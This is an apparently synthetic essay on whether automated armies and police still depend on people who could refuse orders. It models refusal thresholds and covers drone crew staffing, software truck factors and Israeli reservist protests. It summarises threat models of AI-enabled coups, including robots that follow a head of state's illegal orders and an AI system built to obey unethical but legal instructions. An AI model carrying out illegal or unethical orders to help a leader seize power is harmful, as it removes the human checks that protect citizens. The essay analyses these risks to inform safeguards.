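# Human Chokepoints in Automated Armies and Police

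## Why automated force still depends on people

Automated coercion is the use of machines, instead of soldiers or police officers, to watch, threaten, detain or kill people on a state's or group's behalf. Examples include armed drones, camera networks that identify faces in a crowd, and software that selects people for police to stop. People still do much of the work, such as supervising drone flights, checking face matches and making arrests, but armies and police forces are giving machines a growing share of it. This shift matters to the old question in political thought of what can stop a ruler who gives cruel or illegal orders.

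The people who have to carry out orders have traditionally been seen as one check on those who give them, because they can refuse. Several writers on AI argue that this check will disappear once machines can do the enforcing. The obvious reply is that machines also need people.

### Why rulers need their enforcers

No ruler can police a country alone. In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, an essay of 1552–53, the French judge Étienne de la Boétie asked why the majority obeys the small minority who run the state. His answer included custom, education and propaganda, but he also argued that tyranny rests on people who benefit materially from it and so have an interest in keeping it going. *The Political Thought of Étienne de la Boétie*, the edition with Rothbard's introduction, calls them "vast networks of corrupted people" in its heading to the essay's third part. La Boétie concluded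 that nobody has to fight a tyrant, because a tyrant has no power left once people stop supplying and obeying him.

Later political scientists focused more on the circle around the leader than on the whole population. A dictator needs a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, and those supporters can abandon or overthrow a leader who disappoints them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the social effects of very fast AI progress, cites Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' book *The Logic of Political Survival* on this point.

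*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence over their institutions bit by bit, argues that police forces, intelligence services and the military tie a government to human values in two ways. First, soldiers and officers come from the population, so a government that antagonizes them, or does too much harm to the groups they come from, risks that they will overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Second, a whole organization, or one person in it, can refuse to follow a particular order. Even totalitarian states need people to staff their security apparatus.

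In an August 2025 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan (*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help people seize power, described what followed a military coup in Ghana. Discontent spread so widely that the country returned to a more democratic government. Davidson said this happened because military personnel are part of the society they are trying to rule, and because the country could not function well unless the rest of society cooperated.

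Even so, many armies have fired on crowds. Davidson pointed out in the same interview that people who hate a regime may keep enforcing its laws because they expect their colleagues to do so and to think badly of anyone who refuses. So the traditional argument shows that rulers need cooperation, but not that they usually fail to get it.

### The claim that AI removes the need

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the claim at length in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They start from the traditional argument that even a dictator has to share power, because the military needs personnel, the government needs civil servants and the economy needs workers. Sufficiently advanced AI could do all of these jobs, and developers could build it to obey one person, so a leader would no longer have to earn and keep the allegiance of human staff. Strikes and civil disobedience would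 then be much less effective, since machines could take over the strikers' work. The new ruler could eventually discard even the allies who helped in the takeover.

They do not expect AI systems to be this obedient by default, and they think there will be pressure to make military systems follow the law. They worry that a leader will push for obedience instead, probably in a crisis, when few people are checking. In one of their scenarios, an army buys robots to replace soldiers while tensions with a rival power are rising. The robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first, so they sometimes carry out illegal orders. The whole army would not have to switch to robots, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep the other forces from intervening.

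Davidson told Filan that American military personnel strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too, so a president who wanted their help to seize power illegally would be unlikely to get it. But Davidson said it might be entirely legal under current law to program military robots simply to follow the commander in chief.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that today's autocracies need humans to carry out orders. This limits how repressive they can be, because there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be. An autocracy that ran on AI would not have that limit. Amodei worries about democracies too, because AI tools need so few operators that a government might use them to get around safeguards against turning the army and the intelligence services on its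 own citizens. In the United States, these safeguards include the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of soldiers as police. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that automation weakens both of the ties they describe and strengthens the security apparatus. Surveillance could cover more people more accurately, and a state might predict unrest and suppress it before it put pressure on the government. They compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens' taxes, and tend to be less responsive to what citizens want.

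All of this is a forecast. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that every risk they described depended on AI much more advanced than any that existed then, including robots that could fully replace soldiers and manual labourers. Amodei noted nine months later that most weapons used in Ukraine were still not fully autonomous.

The forecasts also differ on how far the dependence would shrink. In the Forethought report, leaders replace human personnel completely. Amodei writes of a handful of people, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a "much smaller coalition". Complete replacement would leave no one whose refusal could hinder a ruler. But if a ruler still needed two hundred specialists, they could refuse, and each refusal would matter much more than one soldier's in an army of two hundred thousand.

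### Dependence that moves instead of disappearing

A drone will not disobey on grounds of conscience, but people still have to build it, program it, direct it at targets and maintain it. A ruler who automates force therefore needs fewer soldiers and police officers to cooperate, but depends more on technical staff and the firms that employ them. Some of their tasks may be chokepoints, meaning that the force stops working if they are not done and only a limited set of people or firms can do them. Retraining the model that identifies targets might well be a chokepoint, while guarding a street seldom is, because a ruler can usually find another guard.

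People who warn that this dependence will end also give some support to the objection. Amodei calls chips and chip-making tools the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and wants democracies to withhold them from the Chinese government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that armies buy their AI from several suppliers, that autonomous weapons have a remote off-switch controlled by humans, and that employees keep their influence over AI development even after AI could replace them. This advice makes sense only if suppliers, the people who control the off-switch and employees have something to withhold.

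The best answer to the objection is in the same Forethought report, which argues that a small group with exclusive access to very capable AI could use it to develop autonomous weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle. The objection is much weaker if AI can do the engineering as well as the enforcing.

Even where force comes to depend on technical staff instead of soldiers, they may not restrain its use as soldiers did. Soldiers in a large army have relatives in every town, so harm to the population affects them much more than it affects a team of forty engineers, who may work for a foreign company in another country. Engineers also have less opportunity to use discretion, because someone who improves a camera's performance at night may never learn what the police did with it, whereas a soldier can see the crowd in front of him. However, an engineer's decision can affect every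 machine that runs the software, while a soldier's refusal takes only one rifle out of use.

### One police drone, from chip factory to patrol

A hypothetical police drone patrols a city district. It compares the faces below with a watch list, follows anyone it matches and calls officers to detain them.

The drone needs a processor that can run an image-recognition model, along with chips for the camera, the radio and the motors. One company may design the processor and another manufacture it, using machines from a third. Engineers train the model on more powerful chips in a data centre. Any of these chip makers can refuse to sell, and a government can forbid the sale. But once a chip is inside the drone, its maker usually has little control over it. A chip maker's refusal would affect the police when they wanted more drones, or spare parts for the ones they had.

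Next, model trainers collect and label images, train the model on them, and test how often it mistakes one person for another. This produces the model weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. If the drone also has a model that interprets written or spoken orders, the trainers have a large part in deciding which orders it will decline.

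Programmers write the code that puts the model to use in a drone. This code steers the drone, connects it to the police database and sets how close a match has to be before the drone follows someone. Suppose the drone may not pursue anyone until an officer has confirmed the match. The software enforces that rule because a programmer wrote it in, and another programmer can take it out.

Police buy the finished drone from a vendor, so they may never meet the people who helped make it. The vendor often keeps running part of the system after the sale. Video may pass through its servers, the software may check for a valid licence before take-off, and bug fixes arrive as updates. When this happens, the vendor's staff have some control over drones already in service, while the chip maker has none.

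An operator launches the patrol drone, watches for faults and takes over when the software cannot handle a situation. An analyst compiles the watch list of names and photographs, reviews the matches and decides which ones deserve a response. Without that list, the drone cannot search for anyone. Automation reduces the number of people needed for both jobs, since one operator can supervise several drones and software can do a first sort of the matches, but it also makes each remaining person harder to do without.

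After the drone lands, it goes to a maintainer, because batteries lose capacity, propellers crack and motors wear out. If the drones are cheap, the police may throw away a broken one and buy another. They then need fewer maintainers, but they need the factory and the vendor more often.

Police officers still make the arrest in this example. A ruler could replace them by arming the drone or sending a robot to the scene. The chip maker, model trainer, programmer, vendor, operator, analyst and maintainer would still have work to do.

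### Refusal, exit and two kinds of leverage

Refusal means declining, openly or by delay, to do a task the force needs. It includes strikes and mutinies, but also an analyst letting the matches pile up unread or a programmer telling a manager no. Exit is refusal by leaving the employer or the country. It takes a person's skills out of the ruler's reach, but usually ends any influence they had from the inside.

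The effect a refusal can have depends heavily on its timing. Build-time leverage is the power people have over what a system will do while they are designing, training or retraining it. Run-time leverage is the power to stop or degrade a system already in use. For the police drone, model trainers and programmers have mostly build-time leverage, while operators, analysts and maintainers have run-time leverage. A vendor that controls both the updates and the servers has some of each.

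Build-time leverage can outlast the person who used it, because a limit that engineers train into a model stays there until someone retrains it. But engineers can easily lose this leverage in an ordinary meeting. In another of the Forethought scenarios, some engineers at an AI company want a new system to have ethical limits beyond the law. Management argues successfully that this would harm productivity, and the finished system will follow unethical instructions as long as they are legal. Run-time leverage can take effect within hours, but the people who hold it have to use it while the ruler is watching and needs them most.

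### What would have to be true

Whether these people and firms can restrain a ruler depends on three things, the first being whether they would refuse to cooperate. An operator who is able to stop a drone may not do so if they believe in the mission, need the salary or do not know what the drone is for.

The second factor is how many people must stop working before the force fails. One maintainer staying home will not ground a fleet, but all of them staying home might, though not necessarily at once. The time to failure is how long the force keeps working after a group of people stops doing its task. It could be minutes if a vendor shuts down a server that the drones need to fly, and years if a chip maker stops deliveries to a police force with full warehouses.

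The third is whether the ruler can replace them, with other people or with machines, or make them work. A refusal disables the force only if the force fails before the ruler finds a replacement. Threats and locked borders can make a replacement unnecessary by keeping the same people at work.

An official's refusal may not stop an order, because a replacement may carry it out. The Forethought report includes the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973 among its examples of officials refusing orders they thought unethical. President Richard Nixon ordered the attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead, and the deputy attorney general, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. Robert Bork, the next in line, dismissed the prosecutor that evening, only a few hours after Nixon's order. The public outcry helped end Nixon's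 presidency ten months later.

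## How many people can stop an automated force

Nixon was able to have the Watergate prosecutor fired even after two officials refused, because he needed only one willing official and had a third to ask. Refusals would likewise fail to stop an automated force if its commander needed only one willing person and had someone else to ask.

### Counting the refusals

If n people can do a task that needs m of them, the ruler has n − m people to spare, so n − m + 1 refusals stop the task. In Nixon's case, m was one and n was at least three, so at least three officials would have had to refuse.

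An automated force depends on several functions, such as operating drones and repairing them. If an indispensable function stops, the force stops. A hypothetical drone force has three such functions. It has 200 operators and needs 120, so 81 have to refuse to stop the force. It has 12 maintainers and needs 8, so 5 have to refuse. Four people each hold the key that the drones require to install software updates. One key holder is enough to authorize an update, so all four have to refuse.

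Stopping the force takes only four key holders, the smallest of these numbers, but they may not be its weakest point because all four would have to agree. Fewer than half of the maintainers can stop it.

To compare the functions, we can assume that each person refuses independently with probability p. The chance that exactly k out of n people refuse is then C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Adding this up for every k from n − m + 1 to n gives the chance that the function stops. For the key holders, the sum has only one term, p^4, which is about 0.008 when p is 0.3.

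| Function | Staff (n) | Needed (m) | Refusals that stop it | Chance of stopping if p = 0.3 | Chance of stopping if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 200 | 120 | 81 | 0.001 | 0.997 |
| Maintainers | 12 | 8 | 5 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Update-key holders | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.008 | 0.06 |

When p is 0.3, the maintainers are by far the most likely group to stop the force, even though the key holders need fewer refusals. The operators and maintainers need almost the same share of their group to refuse (about 41 and 42 percent), but the maintainers' group is much smaller, so its share of refusals varies more by chance. On average, 3.6 of the 12 maintainers will refuse, and the number will often reach the five needed. Among the 200 operators, the average is 60, and the number will almost never reach the 81 needed.

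The ranking changes if people are more willing to refuse. At p = 0.5 the operators are almost certain to stop the force, because 100 of them now refuse on average. A ruler can therefore rely on a large workforce while most of its members are willing to obey, but may lose it suddenly as opinion shifts.

### One failed task ruins the product

Economists have a similar model for ordinary production. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer 1993) models a product that has its full value only if workers complete every task successfully. The paper introduces the model with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because it launched at a temperature that made one kind, the O-ring seals, malfunction. Each worker in the model has a skill level, q, which is the expected share of the product's value that remains after they do their task.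 Expected output is proportional to all the workers' q values multiplied together. With ten tasks and a q of 0.95 for each, the product keeps only about 60 percent of its value on average.

The chance that the drone force keeps working is also the product of the chances that each of its functions continues. At p = 0.3, the chances for the three functions are about 0.999, 0.72 and 0.99, which multiply to about 0.72. The force therefore has a 28 percent chance of stopping, nearly all of it from the maintainers. A force is more fragile when it depends on more functions. If each function has a 95 percent chance of continuing, a force with five functions has a 77 percent chance of continuing, and one with twenty has a 36 percent chance.

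Kremer also assumes that a firm cannot make up for low quality with quantity, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. Similarly, hiring 500 more drone operators would not replace the missing maintainers. But the analogy has a limit, because a ruler can keep spare people within each function. If the force had 16 maintainers instead of 12 and still needed 8, it would take nine refusals to stop it. The chance of that is about 0.03, compared with 0.28 for the original 12. A ruler who knows which function is vulnerable can therefore reduce the risk at the low cost of four extra salaries.

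Because the q values multiply in Kremer's model, improving one worker is worth most when all the others are already good. By the same reasoning, a ruler who already has reliable operators and key holders would gain the most from securing the maintainers' loyalty, and might pay the most for it. The last unreliable group would therefore have considerable bargaining power, at least until the ruler found substitutes.

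### When people do not decide separately

Kremer assumes that workers make mistakes independently, and the calculation above treats refusals as independent too. This is unrealistic for refusals, because colleagues read the same news, have the same managers and face the same threats. A person who sees others refuse may also find it easier to join them.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that there is a 30 percent chance that everybody refuses together and a 70 percent chance that nobody does. Each person still refuses with probability 0.3, as before, but now every function stops with probability 0.3. The operators' chance of stopping the force rises from 0.001 to 0.3, and the key holders' from 0.008 to 0.3, while the maintainers' hardly changes. So shared motives matter most in large groups and in groups that have to be unanimous.

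A real workforce would be somewhere between these two cases. The probability of refusing would also vary by function, since a sensible ruler would give the update keys to the four most loyal people available. The figures in the table show how group size and spare staff affect the outcome, but they are not forecasts.

### How long the ruler has to find replacements

Even if enough people refuse, the force stops only if its time to failure is shorter than the time to replacement, which is how long the ruler needs to find substitutes. The force is then out of action for the difference between the two.

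Some assumed times for the hypothetical force show how this can change the result:

- If too many operators walk out, the drones have to land within a day. Training new operators takes three months, so the force is out of action for almost that long.
- If the maintainers refuse, the drones keep flying for three weeks before too many of them need repairs. The ruler can bring in mechanics from abroad after six weeks, so the force is grounded for about three weeks.
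- If all the key holders refuse, the drones can run on their existing software for six months. The ruler needs one month to set up a new key, so the force never stops.

The key holders are therefore unlikely to act together, and might not stop the force even if they did. Their position would be much stronger if technicians had to open up every drone to make it accept a new key, because replacement might then take longer than six months. The same is true if an enemy found a way to jam the drones, because the ruler might then need a software update within days.

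The ruler also does not have to replace everyone who refuses. If five of the 12 maintainers stop work, seven remain, and one recruit restores the required eight. If all 12 stop, the ruler has to find eight recruits. In general, when r people refuse, the ruler needs r − (n − m) replacements. Refusals beyond the minimum needed to stop the force can therefore keep it grounded for longer.

In practice, replacing people can take a long time. The US Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, has a crew of two, a pilot and a sensor operator who controls the cameras. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a report by the US Congress's audit office, puts the time needed to train a combat-ready crew at about a year. The main training unit was also short of instructors. The Air Force had based the number of instructor posts on a course with 49 training days, but the course had since grown to 83,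 and some of the posts were still unfilled. Instructors may therefore have disproportionate leverage, because the ruler cannot train replacements for anyone else without them.

But an organization in a hurry can take shortcuts. GAO reports that officials responded to the shortage of instructors by temporarily shortening the training. In the early years of its drone programme, the Air Force transferred experienced pilots from crewed aircraft, who needed only three months of initial training, according to *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, a brief by the Washington think tank CSIS. These transfers eventually couldn't supply enough pilots for the growing fleet, but they would still have helped a ruler who needed a few dozen people quickly.

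### The staff behind one drone patrol

Unmanned aircraft need a lot of people. The Air Force counts drone operations in patrols, each keeping one aircraft over an area around the clock. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported an Air Force figure of about 168 people for one patrol by a Predator, the Reaper's predecessor, and 300 for the larger Global Hawk surveillance drone. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives about 170 for a Predator or Reaper patrol and 260 for a Global Hawk patrol, including some 160 imagery analysts.

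CSIS gives a lower figure of 108 people for a Predator or Reaper patrol, which typically has four aircraft. It counts 49 people in mission control and 59 at the site where the drones take off and land. It leaves out the analysts who study the video, which probably explains most of the difference.

Maintaining drones takes more people than flying them. In The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015), the three maintenance entries total 77 people, compared with 14 pilots, 14 sensor operators and a video crew of 30. Predator and Reaper patrols also rely on more than 30 career fields, including weather forecasting, according to Clausen's Air Force article *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities*.

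These headcounts are estimates of n, and m is much harder to estimate. Norton (2016) explains in *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* that the Air Force assigned ten pilots and ten sensor operators to each Predator or Reaper patrol, although a crew is one of each. The others allow for shifts, days off, leave, paperwork and further training. In an emergency, three pilots could cover a patrol for a while by working eight hours a day with no days off. Stopping the patrol would take eight refusals if it needs only three of its ten pilots, but only one if it needs all ten. The number of pilots needed probably falls towards three at the start of a crisis and rises again as they become exhausted.

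Staffing shortages provide a rough test of how many people a force needs to keep operating. According to GAO, the Air Force in September 2019 had 1,320 of its 1,652 authorized drone pilots and 919 of its 1,277 authorized sensor operators, shortfalls of 20 and 28 percent. Drone operations did not stop. The Air Force had also been short of pilots in 2015. CSIS reports that in the 2017 fiscal year the combined Predator and Reaper fleet flew 385,000 hours, about six times as many as all of the Air Force's crewed surveillance aircraft together. Crews bore part of the strain, with too little time for training and leave. Official staffing targets are therefore a poor guide to the minimum number of people a force needs.

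A force can also shrink without stopping. Norton writes that a typical squadron flew five patrols. If ten of its 50 pilots refused, the commander could spread the other 40 more thinly or fly only four patrols. The formula works best for all-or-nothing tasks, such as authorizing an update. With most other tasks, a ruler loses some capacity well before losing all of it, and may give up the least important patrols first.

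Having many staff does not make a function indispensable. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Reaping the rewards* (2015) cites a retired general's presentation, according to which an average drone patrol needed 30 video analysts by 2010. But an analyst who supported special operations told the Bureau that teams there had only three or four people. The analyst also said that when events moved fast, military personnel would cut out the screener, who decides which observations to pass on to the drone crew. Another analyst disagreed, saying that the video team still helped to confirm the target after commanders had authorized force. If the first analyst is right, a mass refusal by screeners would make strikes less careful but would not prevent them.

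Reaper drones used to need a separate crew near the runway for take-off and landing. Nieberg (2026) reports in *Air Force reactivates Reaper drone squadron at Nevada base* that newer technology automates both and lets distant crews control the aircraft by satellite, so missions need fewer people. The autopilot still needs a human crew to ensure safety, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*. A refusal could therefore interrupt a flight at fewer points, but the Air Force still depends on the crews who fly the missions.

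### Author lists and truck factors

The people an AI model depends on are harder to count. Google's 2025 technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models lists more than 3,000 authors. The 2025 paper on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists about 200 and names 18 of them as core contributors.

These lists overstate how many people are indispensable, because companies list people for contributing, even if someone else could have done the same work. They may include people who collected data, tested the model or kept the computers running, and these people often have colleagues with similar skills. DeepSeek's list marks people who had already left, and the company carried on without them. An author list is at best a rough total of n across many functions. It doesn't show m, or which functions have only two or three people.

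The lists also cover only the people who built the model. An army with a copy of the weights might run the model for years without any of them, although it might struggle to retrain it. But the lists usually leave out other people whose work is essential, such as employees of the firms that supply chips and electricity.

Software researchers have tried to measure dependence on individuals more directly. A project's truck factor, or bus factor, is the smallest number of developers whose departure would leave it in serious trouble. The name comes from imagining that a truck hits them. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino et al., 2016) estimated this number for 133 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

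Their method uses each file's history to identify the developers who know it best. As *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) explains, the algorithm repeatedly removes the developer who is an expert on the most files, until more than half of the files have no expert left. The truck factor is the number of developers removed. Unlike the n − m + 1 formula, this method accounts for differences between people. A project that could lose ten developers without much effect might still be in trouble if it lost two particular others.

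About two-thirds of the 133 projects had a truck factor of one or two, according to *The Substrate Collapse* (2026), a paper on how AI-written code affects such measures. *Invisible Labor* (2025) cites a 2019 study in which 57 percent of open-source projects had a truck factor of one and another 25 percent had a factor of two.

Later studies show how much the figure depends on the choice of projects and the definition. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) covers 189.9 million projects and counts the fewest developers who together made half of a project's changes. After merging duplicate accounts, it finds that this number is one for 96.48 percent of projects. Most of these are presumably small personal projects, which have little in common with military software. *Tracking Down Software Cluster Bombs* (2025) looked at widely used open-source software and applied a stricter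 test, under which a project has a bus factor of one only if a single author made 80 percent of the changes. It found a bus factor of 165 for Qt, a toolkit for building user interfaces, and 129 for the programming library GLib.

Developers do not always accept estimates of their projects' truck factor. Avelino and colleagues surveyed developers of 67 projects. In 84 percent of valid answers, the developers at least partly agreed that the algorithm had found the main authors, but only 53 percent of answers were at least partly positive about the truck factor. A project's main authors may be easy to identify even when others could take over from them.

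The "serious trouble" that Avelino and colleagues describe is delayed releases and, eventually, the end of the project, rather than an immediate stop. Working software usually continues to run after its developers leave, so it can take a long time to fail, and new people may learn the code in the meantime. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) examines projects that lost all of their truck-factor developers, and classes a project as surviving if it attracted new ones who took over its maintenance. A low truck factor therefore indicates that few people understand a system, but it does not show that they could shut it down by leaving.

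AI is making even that warning less reliable. *The Substrate Collapse* argues that AI-generated code undermines the assumption behind these measures, that people understand the code recorded under their names. An engineer who appears to be the only expert on a targeting program may have accepted most of its code from an AI system and know little about how it works. Losing that engineer would hurt the ruler less than one would expect from the records, although the ruler might also discover that nobody else understands the program.

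## When operators and intelligence analysts refuse

The people who fly armed drones and study their video could in principle stop a strike, because they see the target and several of them have to act before a missile can hit it. But they seldom refuse openly. The best-known refusals come from Israel, where the air force and the intelligence corps rely heavily on part-time reservists.

### From the camera to the missile

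*Troops Involved in Boat Strikes Face a 'Moral Injury' Risk, Experts Say* (Philipps, 2025) describes the work behind a US strike on a suspected drug boat. Intelligence teams track boats with surveillance drones and satellites. Specialists intercept radio and phone calls, and linguists translate them. Analysts search all this for possible targets, and a targeter calls for a strike on a particular boat. If an armed drone carries out the strike, the sensor operator aims a laser at the boat and the pilot launches the missile. Analysts then study the video to count the dead and wounded.

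Commanders and military lawyers can also take part in a strike before anyone fires. Wes Bryant, a former Air Force strike controller quoted in *UN report says drug boat strikes are war crimes* (Campbell, 2026), says that anyone involved can object. The effect depends on their job. A linguist or analyst can delay a strike by working slowly or leaving something out, possibly unnoticed. A staff officer can formally decline to endorse the plan. A pilot or sensor operator can prevent a launch at the last moment, but the commander can then call in another crew. The delay might still save someone's life if the target moves out of view.

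The people who fire the weapons often know the least about the evidence against their targets. Bryant says that a helicopter door gunner may know only that the targets are supposed to be drug traffickers. An analyst can more easily see that the intelligence is weak, but may never learn whether a particular report led to a strike.

### Israel's reservists

Unit 8200 intercepts communications for the Israeli army. In September 2014, 43 of its veterans and reservists told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that they would no longer take part in actions against Palestinians. Greenberg, in *Israel Intelligence Reservists Say They'll No Longer Spy On Palestinians*, counted 27 reservists among them, though some news reports called all 43 reservists. One of the 43 told Ynet, in *Intel troops*, that everyone involved in the unit's work avoided responsibility for its results.

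The army's spokesman promised "serious disciplinary action", according to St. Louis Jewish Light's *IDF, fellow reservists condemn refusal letter* (2014). Other reservists from the unit published a letter opposing the refusal. Waters (2019), in *An International Right to Privacy*, concludes that the protest seems to have changed nothing. This is unsurprising, since 27 reservists were too few to leave the largest unit in the Israeli army short of staff. Eleven years later, Microsoft was able to do more when it cut off some of the unit's cloud services.

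The next major protest came from a much smaller group, but a much larger share of its members took part. In early 2023, while Netanyahu's coalition was trying to limit the power of the courts, 37 reservists from 69 Squadron, which flies F-15I fighter jets, announced that they would skip training on 8 March. JNS's *Israeli F-15 pilots to ditch training to protest judicial reforms* describes them as nearly all of the squadron's 40 pilots, although The New Arab's *Israeli reserve pilots ditch drill in protest at judicial overhaul* says that the 37 included navigators. They promised to fly any operational missions that day and to report as usual for the rest of the week.

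They may not have carried out even this limited boycott. Overt Defense's *IAF Squadron Pilots Raise Protests Over Domestic Issues* (2023), published a day after the planned absence, says only that they "initially" decided to miss the drills. But reservists in two other squadrons considered similar action, and about two weeks later at least 450 reservists from special forces and cyber units joined the protest, according to DW's *Israel's military reservists criticize judicial reform*.

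Netanyahu paused the legislation on 27 March, after almost three months of huge rallies. He had just dismissed the defence minister, Yoav Gallant, for publicly calling for a pause, and a general strike had closed much of the country. The reservists' missed training day could not have forced the decision, because the air force could still fly its missions. Their protest probably mattered mainly because it helped persuade Gallant that the dispute was endangering the army.

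The coalition resumed work on the legislation in June after compromise talks faltered. On 21 July, 1,142 air force reservists said they would stop volunteering if it went ahead. They included 513 pilots, 235 of them fighter pilots, according to *Israel's Netanyahu faces crisis as some military reservists suspend service* (Friling, 2023). The Jerusalem Post reports that drone operators were also among them. By the next day, some 10,000 reservists from across the military had made similar threats, according to Monash Lens' *Israeli army moves to centre-stage in judicial reform controversy*. Parliament passed the first part of the overhaul on 24 July despite the threats.

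These reservists had more leverage than the 2014 signers. According to JURIST's *Israel dispatch* (2023), only around 11 percent of Israeli reservists are volunteers, and the law obliges the rest to serve. Pilots who had completed their compulsory service could therefore stop without breaking the law. They would also be hard to replace. Air force veterans cited in Cyprus Mail's *Israeli air force reservists threaten to stop volunteering over judicial overhaul* (2023) said that volunteers made up around half of the crews on combat sorties.

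The July threat, despite its size, may have failed because of its timing. The vote came only three days after the air force letter, while a pilot who stops training loses readiness over weeks or months, so the coalition could pass the law first and deal with the damage later. The coalition was also advancing one measure instead of the whole package, and the main trade union federation did not repeat its general strike.

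When Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, protest leaders told reservists to report for duty, so the air force never found out how long it could have managed without the volunteers. The Supreme Court struck down the July law in January 2024. Guy Ziv, a political scientist interviewed in American University's *How Israel's Military Reservists Have Fought for Its Democracy* (2025), calls the reservists a "gatekeeper of Israeli democracy". They made the overhaul more politically damaging for the government, but they did not stop the July law from passing, and they gave up their leverage as soon as they thought the country needed them.

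In April 2025, about 950 current and former members of the Israeli air force signed a letter calling for the return of the hostages held in Gaza, even if this meant ending the war immediately. The air force commander, Tomer Bar, had warned reservists that they would lose their posts if they signed, according to The Irish Times' *Israeli air force chief warns reservists against signing letters opposing Gaza war* (2025). One signer said the letter was not a call to refuse service. The military announced it would remove the active reservists who had signed anyway.

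*Air Force reservists who signed letter against continuing war to be removed* (Zitun and Ganot) reports that active reservists made up only 10 percent of the signers. The air force therefore risked losing about 95 people, far fewer than in July 2023. The threat of dismissal did not end the protest. About 250 veterans and reservists of Unit 8200 published a letter of support, and thousands of people signed other petitions, according to *Thousands of Israeli reservists & veterans back Air Force letter* (Dayan, Kubovich and Peleg, 2025). Netanyahu dismissed the air force signers as a marginal and extremist group. The war continued until a ceasefire in October.

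### American crews who left or leaked

Philipps notes that full-time American military personnel cannot quit like civilians, and that refusing an order is nearly always a crime. Many who object to drone strikes have therefore spoken out only after leaving the military.

Brandon Bryant operated drone sensors until 2011 and began publicly criticizing the programme in 2012. Heather Linebaugh, an Air Force imagery analyst from 2009 to 2012, also wrote about the casualties, as *Former US drone operator* (2013) describes. In 2015, Bryant and three other former airmen wrote in an open letter to President Barack Obama that drone strikes were fuelling terrorism.

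Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, leaked classified documents on drone strikes while working for a military contractor. The news site The Intercept used such documents in a 2015 series. According to one, nearly 90 percent of the people killed in airstrikes during five months of an operation in Afghanistan were not the intended targets. A court sentenced Hale to 45 months in prison in 2021. Such leaks give the public evidence it could not otherwise get, but they do not take drones out of service.

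Operators can limit military operations by leaving if enough of them go. In 2015, the US Air Force was losing about 240 drone pilots a year and training about 180, and it planned to reduce its daily drone patrols from 65 to 60. These figures do not show how many pilots left for moral reasons, since long hours and better-paid airline jobs also drove people away. But a shortage of crews limits what a ruler can do, whatever their reasons for leaving.

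### Does distance make killing easier?

One view is that people kill more readily from a distance because they do not have to face the victim. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s support this view. Participants believed they were giving electric shocks to another person. About 65 percent continued to the highest voltage when the victim was in another room, but only 30 percent did so when they had to press the victim's hand onto a metal plate.

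Drone crews work thousands of miles from their targets but can watch them closely. Philipps reports that teams often follow people for days before a strike, and may see them hug their children. The crew also has to inspect the damage afterwards. According to *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds*, watching people for so long makes them feel familiar. A fighter pilot who drops a bomb and flies home may see much less of the person it kills.

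Studies of drone crews have mostly measured psychological harm, not willingness to fire. In a 2014 study, Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 US drone operators and found that 4.3 percent reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. In 2013, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft, and found similar rates of mental health problems after adjusting for differences such as age and previous deployments. Crews may under-report symptoms, since a diagnosis can stop them from flying. Still, these findings suggest that distance does not spare drone crews the psychological effects of war, but that most of them can keep working.

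Bennet Miller, a former Air Force analyst interviewed by Philipps, was deeply disturbed by a strike but felt unable to refuse to take part. His team watched an Afghan man eat with his family and play with his children, then received the order to kill him. A week later, the intended target's name was back on the strike list, and Miller realized they had killed the wrong man. He said similar mistakes happened twice more. He later became suicidal and left on medical grounds.

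Peter Kilner, a former Army officer who studies the psychological effects of killing, told Philipps that troops often have few misgivings when they kill and struggle with it much later. If that is typical, watching people closely may make crews more likely to leave eventually, but it does little to stop them from carrying out a strike.

### The boat strikes and the Iran war

The American boat strikes that began in September 2025 are a severe test of whether technical staff will refuse. At least 68 strikes had killed 223 people by September 2026, according to Campbell. Many legal experts and former military lawyers consider the strikes illegal, although the Trump administration says they are lawful. American troops have a legal duty to refuse illegal orders.

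In June 2026, USA Today's *US boat strikes killed over 200 people. Service members have questions* found no record of anyone refusing to take part in the strikes. Southern Command, which oversees them, declined to comment on whether anyone had. Some personnel may have objected privately or found a way to avoid the work. Admiral Alvin Holsey, who led the command during the first few months of the strikes, retired early, and some news outlets reported that he had raised concerns. The strikes continued under his successor.

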